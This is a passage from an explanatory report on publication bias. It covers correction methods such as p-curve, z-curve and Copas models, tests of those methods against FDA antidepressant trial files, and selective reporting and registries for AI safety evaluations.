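P-curve examines only significant results, looking at how their p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If every true effect is zero, the p-values spread evenly over that range, whereas real effects make them bunch near zero. In the invented data, six of the seven significant results have p-values below 0.025. Only about half would be expected there if every true effect were zero, so this would be some evidence of a real effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

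*Star Wars at Central Banks* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper about bias in central-bank research, notes that p-curve makes weak assumptions but produces many false negatives. Like Chen and colleagues' method, p-curve assumes that all significant results are equally likely to appear. Morey and Davis-Stober (2026), in *On the poor statistical properties of the p-curve meta-analytic procedure*, raise more basic objections. Adding a stronger study to a collection can weaken p-curve's conclusion, and a single p-value very close to 0.05 can have too much influence. A reply on Data Colada, the blog of p-curve's inventors, argues that the critics rely on implausible edge cases. It also raises the question of whether researchers would draw better conclusions if they abandoned p-curve and went back to assuming no selective reporting. They probably would not, but they could use another method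 to correct for selection.

Z-curve estimates the average power of a set of studies. It models the significant z-scores as coming from a mixture of studies whose signal-to-noise ratios are whole numbers from 0 to 6. The expected replication rate is the average power of the studies that reached significance. The expected discovery rate is the average power of all studies, including unpublished ones, so estimating it requires extrapolating from the significant results.

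Van Zwet, a co-author of the MEDLINE analysis, tested both outputs in a blog post, *Concerns about the z curve method* (2026). In 100 simulated collections, the 95% intervals contained the true replication rate every time but the true discovery rate only 65% of the time. Bartoš, one of z-curve's developers, broadly agreed with the simulation but replied that coverage comes close to 95% when the sample size rises from 100 to 1,000. He also agreed that the original article should have recommended a minimum sample size. The software runs with as few as ten significant results.

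A follow-up post, *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), argues that the data are too weak for the method to work without extra constraints, such as a strong prior on the mixture. Replication Index's *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026) defends the method on the grounds that the simulations do not challenge the replication rate. That is correct, but the discovery rate is the part that concerns missing results. Chen and colleagues also found in their own simulations that z-curve's intervals were too narrow, partly because its fitting algorithm often stops before reaching the best solution.

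Both sides accept that z-curve has the same weakness as the MEDLINE analysis. *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve* concedes that z-curve can overestimate power when researchers favour larger effects even among their significant results.

### Copas models and model averaging

The Copas model has no cut-off at 1.96. It gives each study an unobserved publication score:

> score = γ₀ + γ₁/s + δ

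A study appears if its score is above zero. The score includes a random term, δ, and a positive γ₁ raises it for more precise studies. Bias depends on ρ, the correlation between δ and the random error in the study's estimate. If ρ is zero, publication doesn't depend on that error, so there is no bias. If ρ is positive, studies that overestimate the effect are more likely to appear, especially if they are small.

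This gradual selection may describe AI developers' publication decisions better than a step at a significance threshold they never calculated. But a few results aren't enough to estimate γ₀, γ₁ and ρ along with the mean and spread of the effects. Some analysts therefore fix γ₀ and γ₁ at a range of values and see how the estimated effect changes.

Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias*, put priors on all five quantities instead. They also allow G to have heavier tails than a normal distribution, because they found that corrections are very sensitive to the assumption of normality. Their measure of publication bias compares the estimated mean effect with and without selection, including the uncertainty in each, and runs from 0, when selection makes no difference, to nearly 1. With few studies, the answer still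 depends on the priors.

To support the Copas approach, Bai and colleagues cite a comparison by Schwarzer and others in which the approach did better than trim-and-fill on 157 medical meta-analyses. However, only 22 of these showed signs of selection, and the true effects were unknown. A firmer test needs a record of the missing studies, like those in drug-trial registries.

Bayesian model averaging combines estimates from several models of selection instead of relying on one. The analyst gives each model a prior probability, then weights its estimate by that probability and by how well the model predicted the data. For the invented results, suppose the analyst gives a 90% prior probability to no selection and 10% to the rule that developers publish weak results a tenth as often as strong ones. If t is still 3.1 points and every mean is equally plausible beforehand, the rule ends up with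 about 94% of the weight, and Version C's averaged estimate is 5.9 points.

That average covers only the two models on the analyst's list, and neither allows true effects to rise with the standard error, which would explain much of the same pattern without any missing results. If the analyst added a model that does, the estimate for version C would reflect uncertainty about that explanation. With eight results, the models' weights would then depend heavily on how plausible the analyst found each explanation before seeing the results.

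## What did drug-trial registries show about these corrections?

Selection models estimate the number of missing weak results from the pattern of the published ones. A registry lists studies in advance, so an analyst can count the missing ones instead. An entry normally also gives the study's planned size and main outcome, so a reader can check whether the researchers later reported a different outcome. Some registries also hold results, including some that were never published in a journal.

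In the invented data, the rule that developers publish weak results a tenth as often as strong ones lowered the mean effect from 7.2 points to 3.5. If developers publish every strong result, this rule implies about 20 unpublished evaluations behind the eight published ones, and a registry would show whether they exist. Suppose it lists only four, each large enough to have a standard error of 4 points, and suppose they are missing because their z-scores fell below 1.96. Each one then multiplies the likelihood by the chance of such a weak result:

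> Φ((1.96 × 4 − m)/√(t² + 4²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t still at 3.1 points, the best-fitting mean is 5.9 points, and version C's estimate is 7.8 instead of 8.9. If the registry also held the four results, the analyst could pool all twelve and would not need a selection model.

### Public registries and the FDA's files

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, depends on researchers to enter their own trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, requires a company seeking approval to report all its mid- and late-stage trials of the drug. The agency receives each protocol before the trial starts and the data afterwards. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* (Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud, 2012) reports that FDA statisticians then reanalyse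 the raw data using the methods in the protocol.

The FDA releases its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can compare them with journal articles. Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, point out that a funnel plot can suggest that studies are missing but cannot prove that anyone ran them. The FDA's files document unpublished trials and their results, which makes them a good test of correction methods.

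### The antidepressant trials

For the best-known comparison, published in 2008, researchers took 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and searched the journals for each one. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later extended the comparison.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
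|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations of the depression score in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA files, so the published figure was 32% higher. *Efficacy of antidepressants* notes that Kirsch and colleagues found a similar average benefit, 0.32 standard deviations, in FDA data on four of the drugs. From these similar results, Kirsch's team concluded that antidepressants are ineffective, while Turner's team concluded that each drug beat placebo.

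The files make it possible to calculate directly the relative publication rates that a selection model has to estimate. A negative or doubtful trial was 40% as likely as a positive one to be published, but only 9% as likely to be published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. Selection models don't account for this difference, because they assume that researchers either publish an estimate unchanged or leave it out. For the 11 trials in the fourth column, researchers changed the analysis and published the result. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of publication would not correct the errors these changes introduced.

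Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, found that some of the discrepancy probably came from one such change, replacing an intention-to-treat analysis with a per-protocol analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone assigned to a treatment, while a per-protocol analysis counts only patients who followed the plan.

Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud measured the two kinds of bias separately by comparing the 12 drugs in all 66 possible pairs. When they kept the FDA's effect sizes but left out the unpublished trials, the typical difference between two drugs changed by 61%. When they used only published trials and replaced the FDA's effect sizes with the journals', it changed by 56%. Changed analyses therefore mattered about as much as missing trials. Together, the two biases also distorted the ranking of the drugs. Mirtazapine's chance of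 being the most effective was 7% based on the FDA's data and 30% based on the journals'.

### Registration and the newer drugs

Registration rules tightened after most of these trials. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that trials would have to be registered in advance to be published, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

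Lawsuits added to the pressure. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes how New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. The company had run at least five and published one. In the settlement, it agreed to post summaries of its later trials online.

The 2022 follow-up covers 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Turner and colleagues call a trial transparently published if the journal article agrees with the FDA's verdict. All 15 positive trials met this standard, compared with 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, 11% of negative trials met it (4 of 37, as the follow-up counts the older trials slightly differently). Six of the other eight negative trials in the newer group were never published.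 The remaining two appeared only in a combined article, which reached a significant result because it handled dropouts differently from the original plan.

For the newer drugs, the average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files, so the inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, the gap was statistically significant for the older drugs but not for the newer ones. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared, with both averages at 0.33. This is weak evidence that the bias had gone, because the FDA approves doses that succeed in trials, so leaving out the others removes many of the failed trials.

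Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but say that lawsuits and publicity might have been enough to cause it. In their list of trials, all 22 with a public registry number were published in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one were not. Anyone relying on public registries would therefore have missed every unpublished trial in the group. This doesn't prove that registration causes publication, because five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and probably predate the registration rules.

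Researchers have made similar comparisons for other uses of psychiatric drugs. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported one on antidepressants for anxiety disorders, which found that the average effect was inflated by 15% in journals. The last column of the table shows the publication rate of non-positive trials divided by that of positive trials.

| Trials | Positive trials in journals | Other trials in journals | Relative chance |
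|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 37 of 38 | 14 of 36 | 40% |
| Newer antidepressants | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Antidepressants for anxiety | 40 of 41 | 9 of 16 | 58% |
| Antipsychotics | 15 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 67% |

For the antipsychotics, the average effect was 0.47 in the published trials and 0.23 in the unpublished ones. But only 4 of the 24 trials were unpublished, and including them would lower the published average only from 0.47 to 0.43 if every trial had equal weight. Companies may also have had less reason to hide trials of these drugs. Mavridis and Salanti, in *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health*, suggest that the bias was milder because antipsychotics beat placebo by more.

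### Did the corrections recover the FDA's answer?

Mavridis and Salanti applied three corrections to only the published antidepressant trials. A perfect method would have brought the estimate down from 0.41 to 0.31. They also applied the corrections to all the trials in the FDA's files, where a perfect method would have left the estimate unchanged.

| Method | Published trials only | All trials in the FDA's files |
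|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Egger's regression line | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Copas selection model | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Trim-and-fill added 18 studies, close to the 23 that were actually missing, but removed only half the bias. The Copas model removed slightly more, and its 95% interval, from 0.31 to 0.39, just reaches the FDA's value. However, the model relied on estimates from nine psychiatrists, whom Mavridis and Salanti asked how likely a trial was to be published. On average, the psychiatrists put the chance at 35–45% for a trial with 40 patients in each group and 75–85% for one with 400. They may already have known about the 2008 comparison, which would make this test easier than a real application.

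Egger's line made the estimate worse, replacing an error of 0.10 with one of 0.18 in the other direction. This was partly because smaller trials showed somewhat larger effects even in the complete data. It was also because the bias from selection doesn't follow a straight line. Precise trials of an effective drug nearly always reach significance, so the bias levels off towards zero as the standard error falls, while a straight line fitted to noisier trials continues downwards and overshoots.

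Moreno and colleagues used a different regression on the same journal data and obtained an average close to the FDA's. Mavridis and Salanti describe this regression as relating the effect to the squared standard error, so its curve flattens for precise trials. The bias was also proportional to the squared standard error under the gradual selection rule in the earlier funnel-plot example. The two regressions estimated drug effects of 0.13 and about 0.3, and an analyst with only the journal data would have struggled to tell which to trust.

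*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) tested two corrections drug by drug. One was a regression on the standard error, and the other was a selection model in which a trial's chance of publication depends on its standard error. The table shows five of the 12 drugs, and its last row gives the average distance from the FDA's value across all 12.

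| Drug | Unpublished trials | FDA's data | Journals, uncorrected | Regression | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Escitalopram | 1 of 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Paroxetine | 6 of 16 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Mirtazapine | 4 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Sertraline | 3 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Average error, 12 drugs | | | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

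The regression gave a worse estimate than the uncorrected journal results for eight of the 12 drugs. The selection model improved the estimate for every drug except fluoxetine. Fluoxetine had no unpublished trials and so needed little correction, but both methods lowered its estimate because they assume that biases are exchangeable across drugs. The selection model corrected too little for sertraline, which had three of its five trials missing. Similarly, an analyst who assumed that several AI developers had similar publication habits would underestimate the effects of mitigations from open developers and overestimate those from secretive ones.

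The selection model's success is also less impressive than it looks, because its assumptions largely determine the size of the correction. In the model, the published effect equals the true effect divided by the trial's chance of publication, so an 80% chance lowers the estimate by a fifth. As a starting point, Trinquart and colleagues set this chance at about 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the noisiest. They call these values somewhat arbitrary and warn that such guesses can outweigh the data when there are few trials.

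The bias was also difficult to detect from one drug's results at a time. Ten of the 12 drugs had unpublished trials, but none of the 12 separate funnel plots of published results looked asymmetric. Each plot contained between one and ten trials, about the size of a typical collection of safety results. The asymmetry became clear only when researchers combined the results for all the drugs.

In *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*, Trinquart, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014) compared the number of significant trials with the number expected from the trials' power. The test signalled possible bias in the published trials (p = 0.05) but not in the FDA's data (p = 0.24). When they used each drug's largest trial to estimate its true effect, the test signalled possible bias in the FDA's data as well. In their simulations, a negative result was only weak evidence that bias was absent.

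These tests of correction methods all use the same set of antidepressant trials, so they amount to a single case. None of them tried the step-function models of Andrews and Kasy or the method that Chen and colleagues applied to MEDLINE. *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009) repeats the cautions from Moreno's study that drug companies sponsored all the trials and that the methods are meant for results about benefits. With side effects, a company may prefer to hide the significant results.

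### What registries still miss

Registration works only if researchers do it on time and somebody checks. Turner and colleagues cite evidence that many journals that require advance registration still publish trials registered late or not at all. The requirement also doesn't affect researchers who never submit a paper, and they account for most of the missing results. McGauran and colleagues describe a follow-up of US studies in which journals had rejected only 6 of 124 unpublished studies.

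Registering an outcome helps only if readers compare it with the published one. McGauran and colleagues report that researchers had added, dropped or changed a main outcome in about 40% to 60% of the publications that reviewers compared with their protocols. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials and classifies a few of them differently. It counts ten negative trials that became positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped main and secondary ones. Five more were published as negative, but their abstracts presented the drug as effective.

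Many registered trials also lack results. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected. The uncollected fines are evidence of weak enforcement, but they don't measure what share of trials reported on time. Voluntary databases are no more secure. Drug companies pledged in 2004 to post their trial results publicly, but the industry's shared database closed in 2011.

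An analyst who has a list of trials but not their results can learn that the published average is unreliable, but not what the right average is. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, where McGauran and colleagues work, faced this problem with the antidepressant reboxetine. It knew of 16 trials with at least 4,600 patients but had usable data on only about 1,600 of them, because the manufacturer, Pfizer, refused to provide the rest. The institute said it could draw no conclusion. After bad publicity, Pfizer handed over most of the reports, and the institute changed its verdict to "no benefit proven".

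The FDA's files also have gaps. When Kirsch's team requested data on 47 antidepressant trials, the agency did not disclose the data for nine of them, and none of the nine had shown a significant benefit. The approval files also leave out drugs that the agency never approved and trials that companies ran after approval. McGauran and colleagues add that some companies have submitted only some of their trials to regulators. If antidepressant trials with weak results are missing from the FDA's files too, then the estimate of 0.31 is too high, and so is any corrected estimate that matches it.

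## What is known about unreported AI safety evaluations?

No public list shows which AI safety evaluations developers and researchers have begun, so nobody can count those that were never published, whereas the FDA's files made this possible for antidepressant trials. The evidence on selective reporting is therefore indirect. It comes from audits of what developers disclose, a leaderboard where outsiders could observe private tests, and experiments in which researchers deliberately select results to measure how much scores rise.

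### Where results drop out

Suppose a developer's mitigation is a safety reminder in the system prompt. The developer tries 12 wordings and keeps the one that produces the fewest unsafe answers. It adds the reminder to four checkpoints of a new model, releases one checkpoint and says nothing about the other three. It runs six safety benchmarks on the released version and reports four of them in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release. An employee finds that the reminder does nothing in long conversations but never writes up the result. The developer also keeps a test on biological weapons private because its prompts and answers could help an attacker.

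These omissions distort the record in different ways. Picking the best of 12 wordings on one set of prompts inflates the estimated effect of the chosen wording. Leaving out checkpoints biases the estimate of G, the distribution of true effects, if the developer released the checkpoint on which the reminder worked best. Dropping two benchmarks is like changing a drug trial's main outcome after seeing the data. Not writing up null results makes the average effect look larger. Withholding hazardous findings could bias the average either way, because a developer may keep them private whether or not the mitigation worked.

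Outsiders can occasionally tell that an evaluation took place without learning what it found. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a format for reporting evaluations, gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. The model's December 2024 announcement mentioned a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee but did not give concrete findings or name the committee's benchmarks.

*Reproducibility* (2025) claims that AI researchers seldom publish null results. It attributes this to rejection by reviewers, the lack of citations, the time a write-up takes and funders' preference for positive findings. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show how many results are missing.

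### Selection without significance tests

Developers who never calculate a z-score can't select results by statistical significance, and neither can many researchers. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Both groups may instead favour results in which a model compares well with its competitors.

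Which results go missing depends on how developers choose what to publish. Suppose the true effect is a 6-point reduction on every version. If developers publish only statistically significant reductions, 85% of tests with a standard error of 2 will appear, but only 11% of tests with a standard error of 8. If they publish only reductions of at least 10 points, 2% of the precise tests will appear and 31% of the noisy ones. In that second case, an analyst who wrongly assumed selection on significance would look for missing results mainly among the noisy tests, although a larger share of the precise tests is missing.

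Academic researchers and developers may also prefer to publish different results. Academics can probably publish a successful attack on a well-known defence more easily than a failed one, whereas developers would rather announce a defence that works. Nobody appears to have measured either preference, but the two could partly cancel out in a pool of results from both groups.

Suppose again that every true effect is 6 points and every test has a standard error of 4. Developers publish only significant reductions, which average 10.4 points. Academics publish only reductions below 4 points and increases in unsafe behaviour, which together average a reduction of 1.4. With equal numbers of each, the pooled mean is 5.9, close to the true 6. But the published results vary so much that the unweighted method of moments estimates t, the standard deviation of the true effects, at 2.9 points when it is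 actually zero. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the mitigation works better on some versions than on others.

### Private tests on a leaderboard

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased variants privately and withdraw scores. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site.

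Choosing the highest of 27 scores inflates the result. If all the variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. In a mitigation test with a standard error of 4 points, that would be about 8 points of apparent improvement from luck. The 27 variants were probably not equally good, so some of the top-scoring variant's advantage would have been real.

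Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, not which are safe. Singh and colleagues' figures describe the site as it was in early 2025, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Still, a developer testing safety in private can also run many variants and report only one. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish the score of every model submitted, without letting providers withdraw it, which would make the leaderboard similar to a registry.

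### How much does choosing the best prompt inflate a score?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how searching for a good prompt affects reported scores. They tested 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, not safety. For each model, they ran two search programs with four budgets, and each search produced a shortlist of prompts. The highest score on each shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the search program.

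Their alternative, SIREN, starts with the finished shortlist and a set of questions that the search never used. It splits these questions at random into two halves. The scores on one half give each prompt a weight:

> weight of a prompt with score S ∝ exp(S/τ)

The other half then supplies new scores for the same prompts, and SIREN calculates their weighted average. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. To calculate an interval, it randomly reweights the questions, accounting for each question's effect on both the scores and the choice of weights. With τ set to 1, SIREN's average results were within 0.2 points of the reference.

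The winner's curse accounts for only part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points. If τ is 1, two prompts that score 40% and 30% get weights of about 52% and 48%. The reference uses the same weighting, so it is close to the score of an average prompt on the shortlist, and the best prompt may really be better than that. For a more direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tried picking the winner on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other. Reporting the highest score gave results that averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method. In their simulations, the inflation grew with the number of candidate prompts.

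An error of less than a point would hardly matter for a mitigation with an effect of 20 points. It could matter when a developer compares two similarly effective mitigations, or when the test has few questions and therefore noisier results to select from.

Researchers can also vary much more than the prompt. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for estimates to drift towards a number seen beforehand. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the system prompt, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other details. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of this range must reflect real differences between models, but a researcher could have reported anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by choosing which versions to publish. Each additional version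 takes seconds and costs pennies, so little discourages researchers from searching for the result they want.

### Audits of published documents

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure reporting habits in alignment research directly. Navaie preregistered a study of at least 30 papers and has reported a pilot with ten. Four are about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

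| What the paper contains | Share of ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reporting | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Adequate disclosure of materials and methods | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0% | 0% to 27.8% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| A substantive discussion of limitations | 90% | 59.6% to 98.2% |

Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Navaie argues that even the upper limit of 27.8% shows that independent verification is uncommon in the field, but this holds only if the ten papers are representative. The figure for complete reporting is even harder to interpret, because a paper that mentions no failed experiments may not have had any. The pilot is a reason to run the larger study, but it gives no usable estimate of how many results are missing.

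Larger audits cover developers' documentation. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often only in general terms. They also had language models search for public documents on 50 AI models and score their completeness. Documentation of deception, hallucination and child-safety tests lost the most points. An audit of documents cannot show whether a gap in a model card means that the developer ran a test and hid the result or that nobody ran the test.

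*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result, which leaves little data for the Andrews and Kasy method that compares original results with replications. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain many of these differences, but readers often can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

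Even a fully reported evaluation may describe a model that nobody uses. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers for a traceable link between a published safety evaluation and the version that customers reach, and found no complete link at any of them. Anthropic came closer than most by naming the exact version it had tested, but outsiders could not verify that customers received the same one. A registry of safety evaluations would therefore need to record exact model versions, or analysts could not match its entries to deployed models.

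### Substitutes for a registry

Preregistration can reveal what is missing from a single study. Vaccaro's template has researchers report exact model versions, complete prompts and rules for excluding answers. They also report which models they tested and how many prompts they tried during development, which would disclose the 12 wordings, chosen or discarded, in the invented example. Gringras's preregistered study of agent scaffolds shows that preregistration is feasible for large safety evaluations.

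*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, used a strict plan of this kind. The researchers fixed the tasks, software, scoring and analysis before running three held-out models, and named a fourth in advance as a replacement. If they repaired the test software after running a held-out model, they had to repeat that part of the study with a new held-out model. They later ran two Claude models under the same protocol, but labelled those results exploratory and left them out of the main totals.

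Preregistration lets outsiders count a study's missing results, but they still can't count the studies that nobody registered. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies of human behaviour report smaller effects and more null results than others. That is encouraging, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a preregistration and reporting protocol for AI evaluations in general. Two of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Unless a regulator, funder or publisher requires such a protocol, it will cover only the evaluators who choose to use it.

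Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes something closer to a registry of medical trials. Researchers would submit their plans to a database, ideally linked to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. If nearly all researchers used it, outsiders could count most of the academic experiments that were started, but not private work at companies. Scher concludes that the idea is not very good, given what it would require and its chances of success. He prefers less demanding steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and respected researchers publicly encouraging their publication.

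Reporting standards apply after a developer has decided which evaluations to publish. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers chemical and biological benchmarks, has items on the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. Other items cover what findings would have contradicted the developer's conclusions, and whether the developer registered these in advance. No item covers evaluations that the developer began but did not report, so a developer could meet the whole standard without disclosing them.

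Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards gather results that are already public. The accompanying website, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, displays undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones, on the principle that silence about a safety benchmark is informative. This makes gaps easier to see, but readers cannot tell from a blank field whether the developer ran the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and commitments made before testing to preregistration systems, because published documents rarely record them.

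Third-party auditors could count a developer's unreported evaluations if they had access to its internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to training processes, governance records, staff and information on how the company allocates its computing power. With this access, an auditor could compare the evaluations in the company's logs with those in the system card and publish the number missing from the card, even if the evaluations' contents had to stay confidential.

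Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, so audits can also go unreported. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which would be another form of selection.

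### What the disclosure rules require

Recent rules in Europe and the United States require large developers to report on serious risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which after amendments closely follows SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

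| Rule | What developers must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each model's most serious risks, with evaluation methods and results | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| SB 53, new models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and of outside evaluators' involvement | The public |
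| SB 53, internal use | Regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Similar safety disclosures, plus reports of safety incidents | The public; incident reports go to the state |

None of these rules creates a public list where evaluations are entered before their results are known, so outsiders could not use them to count how many evaluations were started. The AI Office sees more than the public and can request further information, but a model report describes the assessment behind a release, not every test the developer abandoned. SB 53 requires summaries, from which developers can legally remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety.

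The disclosure rules also focus on extreme harms. A developer might have to report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not on each test of a safeguard against ordinary prompt injection. The rules will therefore provide few results for most of the mitigations an analyst might want to pool, and the analyst won't know how those results were selected.

### Objections to a registry

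Hazardous information is the most serious obstacle to a registry. Scher worries that researchers who had registered a plan might feel obliged to publish dangerous results, and that if they didn't publish, others could infer that they had found something. Leaving dangerous topics out of the registry could create conspicuous gaps that point novices towards those topics. Scher adds that this last argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

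Sealed entries would reduce the risk. The public list could show only the developer, the date and the approximate size of the test, while a government institute held the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already recommends a similar approach for reports, in which developers leave out dangerous details, give them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement. Navaie proposes that researchers list what they have withheld and explain why, who can get access, and when they will reconsider. But even a sealed entry reveals that a test exists, so the public categories for the most sensitive subjects would have to be broad.

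Developers could also keep the plan themselves and publish only its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The developer publishes the hash before the test and the plan afterwards, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the plan has not changed. If an outsider could guess the wording of a short plan, the developer should add random characters before hashing it. *PROMPT* (2026), a study of prompts for clinical AI, deposited SHA-256 hashes with its materials in a public archive. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a fundraising page, describes a project to publish hashes of evaluation criteria in advance.

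Hashing alone does not prevent selective reporting. A developer could hash ten contradictory plans and reveal only the one that matched the results, or run the test first and hash the plan later. The registry would therefore have to number each developer's entries and require the developer to reveal every plan by a fixed date, either to the public or to a trusted institution. Detecting tests run before registration would still require an auditor with access to the logs.

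Scher objects that writing up negative results takes time, especially for a venue that other researchers don't respect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that repeating a failed experiment used to take less effort than finding a record of an earlier one, but that language models now make such records easy to retrieve. That makes a record more useful to readers, but someone still has to create it. A registry entry requires much less writing than a paper, and evaluation software could automatically record the model version, mitigation, test, number of prompts and date.

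AI developers also change their models and tests too quickly to register every run, but they could register a rule for what they will test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used such a rule. After testing 14 existing models, the researchers fixed their datasets, settings and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026 and specified which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models later appeared, and the plan called for testing each in 11 configurations on two tasks, so readers know to expect 132 results. An AI developer could similarly promise to run a fixed set of safety tests, with and without its mitigations, on every model it releases. It would not need to register exploratory runs, as long as it did not later use them as evidence that a mitigation works.

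A registry might also fill up with badly run experiments. Scher points out that a failed attempt is hardly evidence against a technique if the researchers weren't competent, and that people able to review the entries may have better uses for their time. The risk of including bad experiments is a good reason to check each registered result before pooling it.

Counting missing evaluations requires much less information from each entry. In the invented registry, counting the four missing evaluations improved the estimate even though the analyst never saw their exact results.

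## When can shrinkage mislead a safety decision?

Version E is the only invented case in which unsafe behaviour rose during the test. Its estimate is -2 points, with a standard error of 5. If every possible effect is equally likely beforehand, this result alone gives a 66% chance that the mitigation does harm on version E:

> Φ(2/5) = Φ(0.4) = 66%

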